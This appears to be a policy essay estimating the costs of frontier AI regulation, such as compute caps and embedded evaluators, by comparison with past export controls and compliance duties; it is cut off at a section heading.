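Chinese developers, whose access to advanced chips has been restricted since 2022, are the closest thing to a test of a limit on AI computing. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, forecast that by 2027 training on older, compliant chips could cost roughly ten times as much as training on the newest ones. It also forecast that developers without access to new hardware would still match earlier frontier models after only two to three years, if better algorithms remained widely available.

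The two forecasts are consistent. CNAS assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight to nine months, and at that rate developers need 27 to 30 months to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

The gap in late 2026 is smaller than that. Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, though he had a reason to stress how short it is. Epoch AI puts the gap between freely downloadable and proprietary models at four months, which also suggests a short lead, since the downloadable ones include Chinese models. If efficiency triples every year, a lag of six to twelve months means a disadvantage of 1.7-fold to 3-fold in effective compute.

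This does not prove CNAS wrong, because its forecast was for 2027 and assumed that the controls would stay at the same technical level and be as effective as possible. In practice, Nvidia sold China chips designed to stay just within the rules, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could use advanced chips in data centres abroad without an American licence. A higher cost also need not cause a lag, because a developer with enough money or government backing can pay several times as much and keep up.

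The best-known cost figure from China, for DeepSeek's V3 model, is often misused in this argument. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI's chief executive had said that GPT-4 cost $100 million, a figure that CNAS notes may include earlier experiments. DeepSeek's figure excludes such experiments, and V3 came almost two years after GPT-4, when better algorithms had made training cheaper for everyone. CNAS's penalty is the difference in cost between the same run on restricted and unrestricted chips, which neither company's figure measures. DeepSeek also used H800 chips, which Nvidia had adapted to the first controls, so the hardware gap had had little time to widen.

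Chinese developers may also have kept up by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, and so gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of China's progress it explains. Distillation depends on someone else training a stronger model, which American developers still do under the chip controls. If a cap applied to every developer, there would be no larger model to copy, and adapting would be harder than it has been under the chip controls.

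### Cheaper limits and weaker limits

When utilities found cheaper ways to meet the sulphur dioxide cap, the public lost nothing, because the cap limited tons of the pollutant itself. A compute limit restricts an input, so if its purpose is to keep developers from building models above some level of capability, every efficiency improvement lowers the cost of the limit by letting developers get closer to what it was meant to prevent. In the example where efficiency triples every year, the cap delays the planned model by 2.1 years, which is also all the extra time the government gets to prepare for it.

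Critics of a cap sometimes argue both that it would be ruinous and that better algorithms would soon make it pointless. Each claim can be true at some rate of algorithmic progress, but a forecast has to use the same rate for both. The cap causes a delay of 5.5 years if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, and 7 months if they improve 60-fold. That delay is both the cost of the cap and its benefit, so combining the cost at the slow rate with the benefit at the fast rate would make the cap look about ten times worse than it does at either rate.

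A government that wanted to hold capability down for longer would have to keep lowering the cap. With efficiency tripling each year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^25 after one year and 10^25 after two. The lower cap would cover smaller developers and many more training runs, making compliance and enforcement more expensive. CNAS estimated in 2024 that cheaper hardware and better algorithms together reduce the cost of training a model of given capability about 1,000-fold in five years, so a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million. *The Closing Window* warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

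## Earlier controls on computers, encryption and satellites

In the 1990s the United States required licences to export computers above a set speed, and within a few years desktop machines exceeded that limit. The United States also restricted exports of encryption and, from 1999, treated commercial satellites as weapons. All three industries warned of heavy losses, adding to an older debate about what export controls cost the whole economy.

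### The estimates of 1987 and 1993

During the Cold War, American firms needed licences to sell many goods with military uses, even to allies. The allies coordinated their own controls through a committee called CoCom, but American rules were stricter and, for example, also covered what a foreign buyer could resell. A National Academies panel commissioned a consultant, Finan, to estimate the cost of the American controls. *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put it at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs for 1985.

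| Component | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc and China | 1.4 |
| Firms' paperwork | 0.5 |
| Licences refused | 0.5 |
| Research not done | 0.5 |
| Profits lost | 0.5 |

The largest figure, $5.9 billion, is based on the measured effect of controls on one product group, analytic instruments. The United States had first loosened and then tightened its reading of the rules for these instruments, and the effect on trade suggested that the controls reduced exports by 7 to 12 percent. Finan applied a rate of 10 percent to all individually licensed exports to CoCom countries, and somewhat higher rates to other Western countries, where interviews suggested the controls did more harm. Finan used half the rate for exports under bulk licences and a tenth of it for goods that needed no application. Using 7 or 12 percent throughout would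 change the estimate to $4.1 billion or $7.1 billion. A bigger uncertainty is whether exports of aircraft parts and machine tools respond to controls as analytic instruments do. Finan said only that there was no clear reason to think the instruments unusual.

The figure for the Soviet bloc depends even more on judgement. European and Japanese firms sold about $16 billion of manufactures there, and Finan estimates that nine-tenths of this was sold without a licence. If American firms could have won a tenth of the unlicensed trade, they lost $1.4 billion. The same assumption applied only to licensed goods gives a loss of about $0.1 billion.

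The total also counts some money twice. Firms pay for research and earn profits out of their sales, so the lost sales already include most of the last two items. Without those two items, the total is $8.3 billion. But Finan left out small firms that never tried to export and foreign customers who came to regard American suppliers as a last resort, and considered the estimate conservative.

Most of that $8.3 billion is revenue, and the loss to the economy is smaller because workers and factories can move to other uses. In *Export Controls*, an analysis for Congress, Elwell (2000) draws on studies of other trade restrictions to estimate the economic loss at 5 to 35 percent of lost sales, most likely 10 to 15 percent. Applying the 10 to 15 percent range to Finan's lost sales and refused licences gives a loss of $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. Adding the cost of paperwork, which takes up working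 time, brings the total to at most $1.7 billion, less than a fifth of the headline figure.

The job-loss estimate has the same weakness. Finan multiplied $7.3 billion of lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion, which assumes that nobody found other work. The panel was more restrained in its report, which the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* quotes as saying that controls were "not a leading cause" of the recent decline in American trade. Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official, rejected the report's conclusions. As quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987), he objected that weaker controls would help Soviet spies, but he did not dispute the arithmetic.

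The economist J. David Richardson re-examined the question in a 1993 book and, according to Elwell, put lost exports at $10 billion to $40 billion a year, most probably $21 billion to $27 billion. Elwell converts this into an economic loss of about $2 billion to $4 billion. *Sizing Up US Export Disincentives* (Richardson and Sundaram 2013) gives $15 billion to $25 billion for the early 1990s. These figures are higher than Finan's, but they neither confirm nor refute the 1987 estimate because they cover a later period with more trade and do not use Finan's 10 percent.

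*Peers and Tiers and US High-Tech Export Controls*, by Sundaram and Richardson, shows how quickly estimates of the cost of export controls go out of date. It estimates that controls cost American exporters roughly 5 percent of sales in seven broad high-tech categories in the early 1990s, but only slightly more than 1 percent by the mid-to-late 2000s. Applying the old rate to the new trade figures would have overestimated the loss four- or fivefold. Sundaram and Richardson used a gravity equation, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from their size and distance, and compared the United States with rival exporters. They think American firms became good at shifting their efforts to customers and products with fewer restrictions. The countries targeted by the controls did less well, and were still missing half the high-tech imports they could have had from the ten exporters in the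 study.

Newer forecasts have not always improved on Finan's method. ITIF (2019) predicted that new controls on emerging technologies would cost American firms $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years. It assumed export cuts of 5, 10 and 20 percent, whereas Finan measured the percentage for one product. ITIF's highest estimate is four times its lowest because its largest assumed cut is four times its smallest.

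### Fast computers

The United States defined a high-performance computer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how the government kept raising the threshold above which exporters needed a licence. From 1996, the threshold depended on the destination. The later rows in the table are for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India.

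| Date of decision | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, or about twofold a year. If the speed of single chips doubled every 18 months, they became only about 100 times as fast over the same decade. The threshold rose faster than chip speed because machines used many processors and the government worried less about exports after the Cold War.

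When the government left a limit unchanged, ordinary computers reached it in about three years. In 1996 the government set a lower threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, and a 1997 law required exporters to give notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to the sensitive countries. By March 1999, a single Pentium III chip performed nearly 1,200 MTOPS, so an office computer with two of them exceeded the threshold. That year the rules also applied to Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* says Apple could not sell it in 50 countries at launch. Apple used the ban in its advertising. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, around the 1996 limit for civilian buyers and at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

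In the 1997 law, Congress made the controls harder to keep current by delaying any higher notification level until six months after the president had justified it in a report. Computerworld's *ITI pushes further export control relaxation* reports that the changes announced in summer 1999 took effect on 23 January 2000, when the administration was about to announce further changes. Dan Hoydysh of Unisys, who spoke for a coalition of computer makers, said even a revision every six months barely kept pace with new products.

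#### What makers and auditors said about cost

Computer makers seldom gave a figure for their losses. They argued that customers could buy equivalent machines elsewhere, so the controls reduced their sales without protecting anyone. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports' *CCRE Calls on House Armed Services Committee*, from October 1999, said that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were widely available from American and foreign manufacturers. Earlier that year, an industry coalition had estimated that foreign firms would sell nearly 800,000 computers above the 2,000-MTOPS limit in 1999.

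Congress's auditors had found much less foreign competition. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) identified three Japanese companies as the only global rivals, and two of them reported no sales to the sensitive countries. One German company had made a few such sales. Japan and Germany had controls much like the American ones. China and India built their own machines of roughly 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, but with American technology.

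GAO and the Commerce Department were partly addressing different questions. GAO asked whether foreign suppliers sold comparable machines without restriction. The department replied that this was a Cold War concept and that the relevant test was whether a machine was on sale everywhere, whoever made it. The department's test made some sense for security, since a weapons laboratory can use a resold American computer as well as a Japanese one. GAO's test is better suited to measuring the cost to industry. If the laboratory buys an American machine through a dealer in a third country, the control has failed but the manufacturer has still made a sale. It loses the sale only if the buyer goes to a foreign competitor or gives up.

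The government's main evidence for raising the limits in 1996 was a Stanford University study, which concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive for government and industry. GAO found that the study never calculated those costs and that its criteria were vague. For instance, the number of units at which a model becomes hard to track could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand.

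In fiscal year 1995, before the 1996 change, the Commerce Department received 459 applications to export high-performance computers. It approved 395 and refused one, and applicants withdrew the rest. In fiscal year 1997, it received 125, approved 42 and refused six. Refusals must therefore have cost computer makers very little in 1995. Makers could still have lost sales to customers who would not wait for a license or who never asked an American firm for a price, but those sales would not appear in licensing records.

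By 2004 the controls put little trade with China at risk. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that American firms exported $780 million of computers and components to China that year, about 3 percent of such exports worldwide. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software bound for China were worth $35 million. However, these figures reflect the rule after it was relaxed, and computer makers had complained about the earlier, stricter version.

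#### Predictions that came too early

Without a forecast in dollars, we cannot calculate a forecast ratio, but we can test some of the technical predictions. The Stanford team's prediction that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997 was right about the direction but too early. Of the high-performance computers that American firms exported between January 1996 and September 1997, about 85 percent ran at 2,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, although most went to countries where no limit applied.

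The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was based on a similar prediction, that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be common. In 2002 GAO checked with the ten manufacturers named in the president's report. Only Unisys had such a machine, and Hewlett-Packard, the chip's biggest backer, had released no server with more than 16. IT World Canada quotes the auditors as saying that the availability on which the decision depended "has not materialized". The government still later removed the licence requirement for computers up to 190,000 MTOPS, except for embargoed and sanctioned destinations, in line with an agreement among exporting countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

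Firms that want a higher threshold have a reason to predict fast progress, and in this case officials relied on them for evidence. In August 2000 the government set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because industry expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be on sale early the next year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) objected that the president's report discussed only 22 of the 172 known military uses at or below that speed. By then the threshold followed the market, which kept the cost of the control down but left its security purpose unclear.

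The rule was also easy to get around. GAO reported that engineers had linked readily available computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. An Indian research centre had such a cluster. But scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without the manufacturer's software their operators had to do much of the work by hand.

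#### How this compares with a FLOP threshold

A compute threshold for training is less exposed to both problems. It counts the total work done in a training run, so a developer can't get under it by spreading the run over many small machines. It is also much further from what consumer hardware can do. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would have to become about 38,000 times as fast to reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. Even if chips doubled in speed every 18 months, that would take about 23 years, whereas office computers reached 2,000 MTOPS in three.

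A FLOP threshold falls behind the largest systems faster than the MTOPS limit did. The government raised the MTOPS limit about twofold a year, while the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. A threshold set at the size of the largest run covers only the frontier at first, but three years later it is 1/125 the size of the largest run. The MTOPS limit became outdated mainly because it came to cover machines nobody had meant to control, and raising it fixed that problem. Raising a FLOP threshold spares more developers but also exempts models that better algorithms have made more capable.

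The unit of measurement can also become outdated. By 1997, experts found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two, and in December 2005 the exporting countries replaced the measure with one based on floating-point operations. Compute thresholds may need a similar change, since they can leave out computing done after the main training run.

### Encryption

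Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States long treated encryption products as munitions. In the early 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The government raised that limit to 56 bits later in the decade.

A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a key of fixed length effectively loses one bit in that time. A French student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days in 1995, and in January 1999 a volunteer network and a purpose-built machine broke a 56-bit key in less than a day. Faster computers had already brought products that nobody wanted to restrict under the computer threshold. They also made the encryption permitted under the key limit worthless, so the cost of leaving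 that limit unchanged rose every year.

In the mid-1990s the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer companies' chief executives, warned that American firms could lose up to $60 billion in sales and 200,000 jobs by 2000 because of the controls. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, predicted that the controls would cost the economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. The trade association CCIA (1999) gave no figure but argued that the controls encouraged foreign competitors and moved jobs and product development abroad.

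Estimates this large have to include sales of whole systems, not just the encryption in them. Suppose a bank will buy a $1 million computer system only with strong encryption, which accounts for $10,000 of the price. The American firm loses $1 million if the bank buys a foreign system instead, but only $10,000 if the bank buys the American system and adds foreign encryption software. A forecaster has to guess how many customers would do each, and that guess can change the total a hundredfold.

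The National Research Council assessed the controls for Congress in its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. It was wary of any estimate of the total cost because it was unclear what to count. It considered a few hundred million dollars a year a plausible minimum for the market affected, and expected this to grow. The chief executives' $60 billion is about 200 times $300 million, but the two estimates could be consistent because the council's was a minimum and the executives' a maximum. The council recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them.

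Foreign availability was a stronger argument against controls on encryption than against controls on computers, because anyone can copy software and academics had published the best methods. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. That count does not show how many customers bought the products or whether they were as good as American ones, but the makers needed no scarce chips or American parts to produce more.

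In September 1999, as Elwell describes, the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length after a technical review, and the new rules followed in January 2000. Industry forecasts probably helped bring about this change, which left the largest of them untested. Most of the five years covered by the Economic Strategy Institute's forecast came after the change. The chief executives' forecast assumed that the controls would stay as they were until 2000, but the government loosened them in several steps before then. Strong software sales during the internet boom do not refute the forecasts, just as record chip sales during the AI boom do not show that chip controls cost nothing. It would also be wrong to credit the forecasts with predicting a disaster that the relaxation prevented.

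### Satellites

Controls on commercial communications satellites, by contrast, became stricter. In the 1990s the Commerce Department licensed satellite exports, and American companies launched some of their satellites on Chinese rockets. After two of these companies, Loral and Hughes, were accused of passing technology to China in the process, Congress moved satellites and their parts back to the State Department's munitions list from March 1999. Exporters then needed a weapons licence even for sales to allies, and foreign manufacturers that used American parts needed American permission to sell the finished satellite.

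Satellite manufacturers warned that buyers would go elsewhere, and the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue did fall, from more than 60 percent in the late 1990s to about 40 percent by the mid-2000s, according to the Satellite Industry Association. The best-known estimates of the cost were made after the rule, so they are attempts to measure the loss rather than forecasts of it.

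| Source | Period | Lost sales | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Industries Association, 2012 | 1999–2009 | $21 billion | about $1.9 billion |
| CSIS working group, 2008 | 2003–2006 | about $2.4 billion | about $600 million |
| Commerce Department, 2014 | 2009–2012 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $250 million to $500 million |

The two lower estimates come from surveys that asked companies what they had lost because of export controls. The Aerospace Industries Association's figure is close to what the loss would be if the rule caused the entire 20-point fall in market share. Satellite manufacturing brought in roughly $10 billion a year worldwide in the 2000s, and 20 percent of that is $2 billion. The CSIS figure would account for about 6 of the 20 percentage points.

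Other causes could easily account for much of the rest. Telephone and internet companies cut their spending after the crash of 2000, and satellite orders collapsed. European manufacturers had become serious competitors and benefited for several years from a weak euro. Operators ordered about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a single contract could move the annual share of orders by 5 percentage points.

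The surveys could overstate or understate the sales lost to export controls. A company can blame the controls for a contract it would have lost on price, but it can't report customers who never approached it. Some customers clearly avoided American suppliers. The French manufacturer Alcatel designed a satellite without controlled American parts so that buyers could launch it on a Chinese rocket, and Chinese operators bought it. The rule therefore probably caused a substantial part of the fall, perhaps a third to a half, and $21 billion looks like an upper limit.

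Alcatel's satellite is also the best evidence in these three cases that a control can cause a lasting loss. Controls do not always cause one. By the late 1990s, the former Soviet countries had no formal barriers to American farm products, although many people had said that the United States ruined its reputation as a supplier when it restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980. A grain buyer can return to an old supplier with the next shipment, but a manufacturer that has paid to design American parts out of its satellites has less reason to go back when the rule changes. The satellite rule changed in 2014, when the government returned most commercial satellites to Commerce Department licensing.

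Finan saw the same pattern in 1985. The economic cost of controls fell mostly on less sensitive goods, because foreign firms could already make them, and was smallest for the most advanced goods, which buyers could not get elsewhere. Buyers of advanced AI chips also had no other source at first, but the longer a control lasts, the more reason its targets have to develop one. Estimates like Finan's cover a single year, so they omit the cost of that shift.

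## Duties whose cost grew after the rule was adopted

Export controls can become more expensive as foreign buyers find other suppliers. Some domestic rules became more expensive because officials estimated the cost before anyone had settled how much work the rules required. Underestimates are a minority in the reviews of past forecasts, but those reviews mostly cover rules that set a limit on a pollutant or called for known equipment. A company can tell more easily whether it has installed a filter than whether its controls are "effective". The cost of an open-ended duty to have effective controls depends on what auditors, inspectors and courts later accept as enough.

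### Audits of internal controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, a public company's managers must assess its internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. An outside auditor must then give its own opinion of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, wrote the rules for the managers' assessment.

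In its final rule of June 2003, the SEC estimated that the managers' part would cost $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company, and acknowledged that it had limited data. It assumed that each of about 13,632 companies would need 278 hours of its own staff's time (SEC, 2003). The agency had already raised its estimate once because companies protested that the first version was far too low. Their protests corrected part of the underestimate, but the revised figure was still far too low.

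Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, surveyed companies several times about the cost. These averages include auditors' fees.

| Survey | What companies reported | Average per company |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | Expected cost of the first year | about $2.5 million |
| July 2004 | Expected cost of the first year | $3.1 million |
| March 2005 | Actual cost of the first year | $4.4 million |
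| 2007 | Actual cost in fiscal 2006 | $2.9 million |

The ratio of $91,000 to $4.4 million, 0.02, is not a fair measure of the forecast because the surveyed companies were larger than the average public company and the SEC's figure excluded auditors' fees. The SEC's total of $1.24 billion is a better test. In January 2004, companies expected to spend nearly $2 million each before those fees. At that rate, 620 companies would have used up the total, and the rule covered more than 20 times as many. The SEC's error was mainly in its estimate of staff time. The surveyed companies expected to need about 12,000 hours, 43 times the SEC's figure, and their size can explain only part of the difference.

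The companies' own forecasts were also too low, even though the companies had good reason to exaggerate. The January forecast was 57 percent of the first-year cost and the July forecast was 72 percent, although different companies answered each survey. Some of the spending, however, went toward an older duty. Since 1977, American law had required public companies to keep adequate accounting controls, so a company that had neglected them was partly paying for overdue work.

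The cost grew mainly because the auditors' instructions came after the SEC had made its estimate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the same Act created to supervise auditors, issued its standard nine months later, in March 2004. The standard required auditors to gather their own evidence about each important control and to report a serious weakness wherever there was more than a remote chance that a material error would get through.

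Auditors had good reason to read this broadly. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had collapsed in 2002. An audit firm that missed a weakness could face lawsuits and sanctions from the new board, and its clients paid for any extra testing. Managers had to certify their company's reports personally and faced criminal penalties for knowingly false certifications, so few wanted to argue for less testing.

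In 2007 the board replaced its standard with one that let auditors focus on the biggest risks and rely more on work by the company's staff. The SEC issued guidance for managers that year. In a later survey, the SEC noted that people generally viewed the cost as "unexpectedly high". It found that the average cost for companies with both duties fell from $2.87 million before the reforms to $2.33 million afterwards, a 19 percent drop.

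The reforms probably account for only part of the fall in costs. The association's surveys suggest that costs had already fallen by a third by fiscal 2006, as companies finished documenting their controls for the first time. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Compliance Survey* (2011) by Protiviti, a consultancy that sells compliance services, also reports that costs tend to stabilise or fall after the first years. An estimate based on the first year alone would therefore have been too high for later years, though the SEC's estimate was too low for the first year and later ones alike.

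Smaller companies avoided the most expensive part, the audit. The SEC postponed it for them several times, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. The delays and the exemption limited the total cost, but they also mean nobody knows what those audits would have cost.

### Nuclear construction

American nuclear power plants had to meet safety requirements that changed during construction. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which plants begun after 1970 exceeded their estimated construction cost by 241 percent on average. Their actual cost was 3.4 times the estimate, a forecast ratio of about 0.3. These estimates covered whole plants, and there is no usable forecast of what the safety rules alone would cost.

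Forecasters expected nuclear plants to become cheaper with experience, typically by 1 to 10 percent for every doubling of total capacity. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined 107 American plants and found that costs instead more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. The first plant was the cheapest for three of the four standard designs they studied, so the mix of designs does not explain the increase.

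To find out why, they broke down the cost of one component, the containment building, which is the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its direct cost (materials and the labour to install them) more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30 percent of the increase came from inspectors and other safety staff interrupting work on site, and another 30 percent came from redesign. The remaining 40 percent or so came from other productivity losses, caused by problems such as low morale and missing tools.

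Opponents of regulation often find the 30 percent figure the most interesting, and it is easy to misuse. Direct containment costs were only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so the 30 percent is not the safety share for a whole plant, and it is not a maximum either. The redesign served several purposes, including safety. A new reactor could cool itself without an operator's help, but its containment needed a steel shell five times as thick. Safety rules may also have contributed to the low morale.

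Eash-Gates and colleagues identified which construction costs grew for whole nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987, but could not determine how much of the growth was due to regulation. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase, although the reactor design they studied stayed the same. A 1988 government account blamed many problems, including the growing number of safety rules, repeated design changes in response, work that had to be redone, and managers' preoccupation with inspections.

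Skilled workers on the sites were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, according to interviews from the period, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, had too little room to work, or got in the way of other crews. At two recent projects, crews installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's estimating guidelines assumed. Builders pay for this lost time as wages, so it does not appear as a separate expense.

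Delays added interest costs, which the construction figures above exclude. Interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun a decade later. A plant with construction costs of $1 billion would therefore have cost about $1.5 billion in total in the first period and $2.9 billion in the second. Higher interest rates account for some of that difference.

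### Research on dangerous microbes

The United States tightened its controls on dangerous microbes after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The rules require laboratories that hold anything on a government list of "select agents" to register, admit inspectors, and allow access only to people the government has screened.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a control. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports the number of papers published per million dollars of funding, which can be inverted to give the cost per paper.

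| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 to $333,000 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 to $167,000 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 to $59,000 | 1.5-fold |

Elizabeth Casman, one of the researchers, said the result meant that select-agent research had become two to five times as expensive, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*. But the cost per paper also rose for the unregulated bacterium. After dividing by that increase, the cost per paper rose 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

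Even the adjusted figures probably overstate what the rules cost. The team acknowledged that it could not match funding to particular papers (CIDRAP, *News Scan*, 2010). Morse, who works for one of the agencies that enforce the rules, adds that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost much more than work with cells, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding surged after the attacks, and some of it probably went into projects that would not produce papers for years.

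Scientists still published many more papers on both microbes after 2002, more institutions took part, and new researchers entered the field, though many soon left. Extra funding can raise total output and so hide a loss of efficiency, just as the AI boom hid chip makers' lost sales in China. In the team's interviews, scientists said their partnerships had survived but sharing samples had become slow and tedious, especially with foreign laboratories. In an earlier survey that Morse cites, about 40 percent of select-agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades.

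The duties also kept changing. After a presidential order in 2010, officials moved 13 agents into a top tier, and laboratories that held them had to add three physical barriers, intrusion alarms and ongoing checks on staff. Some agencies also imposed stricter programmes than the federal rules required, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. No usable forecast of the lost research exists, so we can't calculate a forecast ratio for this case.

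### Data protection in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, restricts how companies collect, keep and use personal data. The visible costs of complying are lawyers, consent forms and data-protection officers. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to look for a less visible cost.

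The researchers compared European companies with similar American ones before and after the law took effect. Judging by the American companies, the European ones came to store 26 percent less data and do 15 percent less computing than they would have without the law. The researchers estimate that this was equivalent to the effect of a 20 percent average increase in the cost of data. A compliance budget would not include this effect, because companies aren't billed for analyses they decide not to run.

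Some of the deleted data may have been worthless, in which case companies lost little by deleting it. The records also come from a single provider, so a move to another provider could look like a reduction. One purpose of the law was to reduce storage of personal data, so part of the decline benefited the people concerned.

The European Commission had forecast that one law for the whole Union would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs. That forecast covers paperwork and leaves out changes in how companies use data, so it did not forecast what Demirer and colleagues measured.

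### How the costs grew

The price of a known method is usually close to a ceiling on the cost of a pollution rule, but an open-ended duty has no such ceiling. Under section 404, auditors decided how much testing was enough, and their firms bore the liability for doing too little and earned fees for doing more. Nuclear inspectors did not pay for the time crews spent waiting for the extra checks they requested.

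For duties that apply to each stage of a project, the cost is roughly:

cost = stages × reviews per stage × cost of each review, including waiting + rework

Small errors in a forecast's assumptions multiply. If a project has 50% more stages than expected, 50% more reviews at each stage and a 50% higher cost per review, the total cost before rework is 3.4 times the forecast. Rework adds to this when the requirements change after the project has begun. A forecaster who counts only the reviewers' fees will also miss the cost of waiting, which may be the largest item.

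Regulators need not avoid judgement, because a precise rule can be cheap to follow and still fail to address the danger. Auditors following a fixed checklist, for example, might have missed the next Enron. But a cost forecast for an open-ended duty should include assumptions about who will interpret the duty and what that person stands to lose.

### Embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements of a federal law, including outside evaluators inside AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would have access like that of employees and would check, among other things, how a company trains its models and whether it follows its stated practices.

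The direct cost of the evaluators would be small. Suppose a company with 2,000 technical staff, who cost $1 million each per year, takes on ten evaluators at $500,000 each, or $5 million a year. If answering questions and waiting for clearance takes up 2 percent of the staff's time, the company loses another $40 million of work a year. A forecast that counted only the evaluators would capture one-ninth of the total. These figures are illustrative, and the total depends far more on the 2 percent than on the evaluators' salaries. Evaluators could also save money by noticing a fault before a developer wastes weeks of computing on it.

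The nearest precedent is the resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing at power plants in the late 1970s. Productivity on nuclear sites fell sharply soon afterwards, but the Three Mile Island accident happened in the same period, so the timing does not show how much the inspectors contributed. Bennett argues that living on the site matters less than continuous attention from people who know the company well. They could also be cheaper for the company to deal with than a new audit team every year, since it would not have to explain its systems again.

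Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting evaluators, but thezvi writes that neither gives them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect and find the process expensive and annoying. A law that enforced the commitments in full would therefore cost more than the current voluntary arrangements do.

Liability could raise the cost further. Amodei writes, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Courts could then find a developer careless even if it had passed every required test, so its lawyers would recommend extra tests. Removing the liability would lower the cost but also give developers less reason to be careful. Legislators would do better to shield only evaluators who follow a published test plan in good faith, and leave the developer liable for harm.

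Costs may not grow, though. Thezvi expects that a reluctant developer could satisfy a duty to report risks with a document that reveals little. Spending would then stay low because the duty achieved little. Spending on the coke-oven standard was similarly low when steel companies did not fully comply with it.

A shortage of evaluators is more likely to raise the cost at the start. The pool is small, though Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, exaggerates in arguing that hardly anyone outside the leading developers and groups close to them could do the work. Fortune (2026) predicts that the FRONTIER Act will create a market that attracts engineers and auditors, but that would take time. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework would give covered developers six months to hire an evaluator.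 If they all had to hire at once, fees would rise, so legislators could start with the largest companies and add others as more evaluators became available.

### Approval of individual training runs

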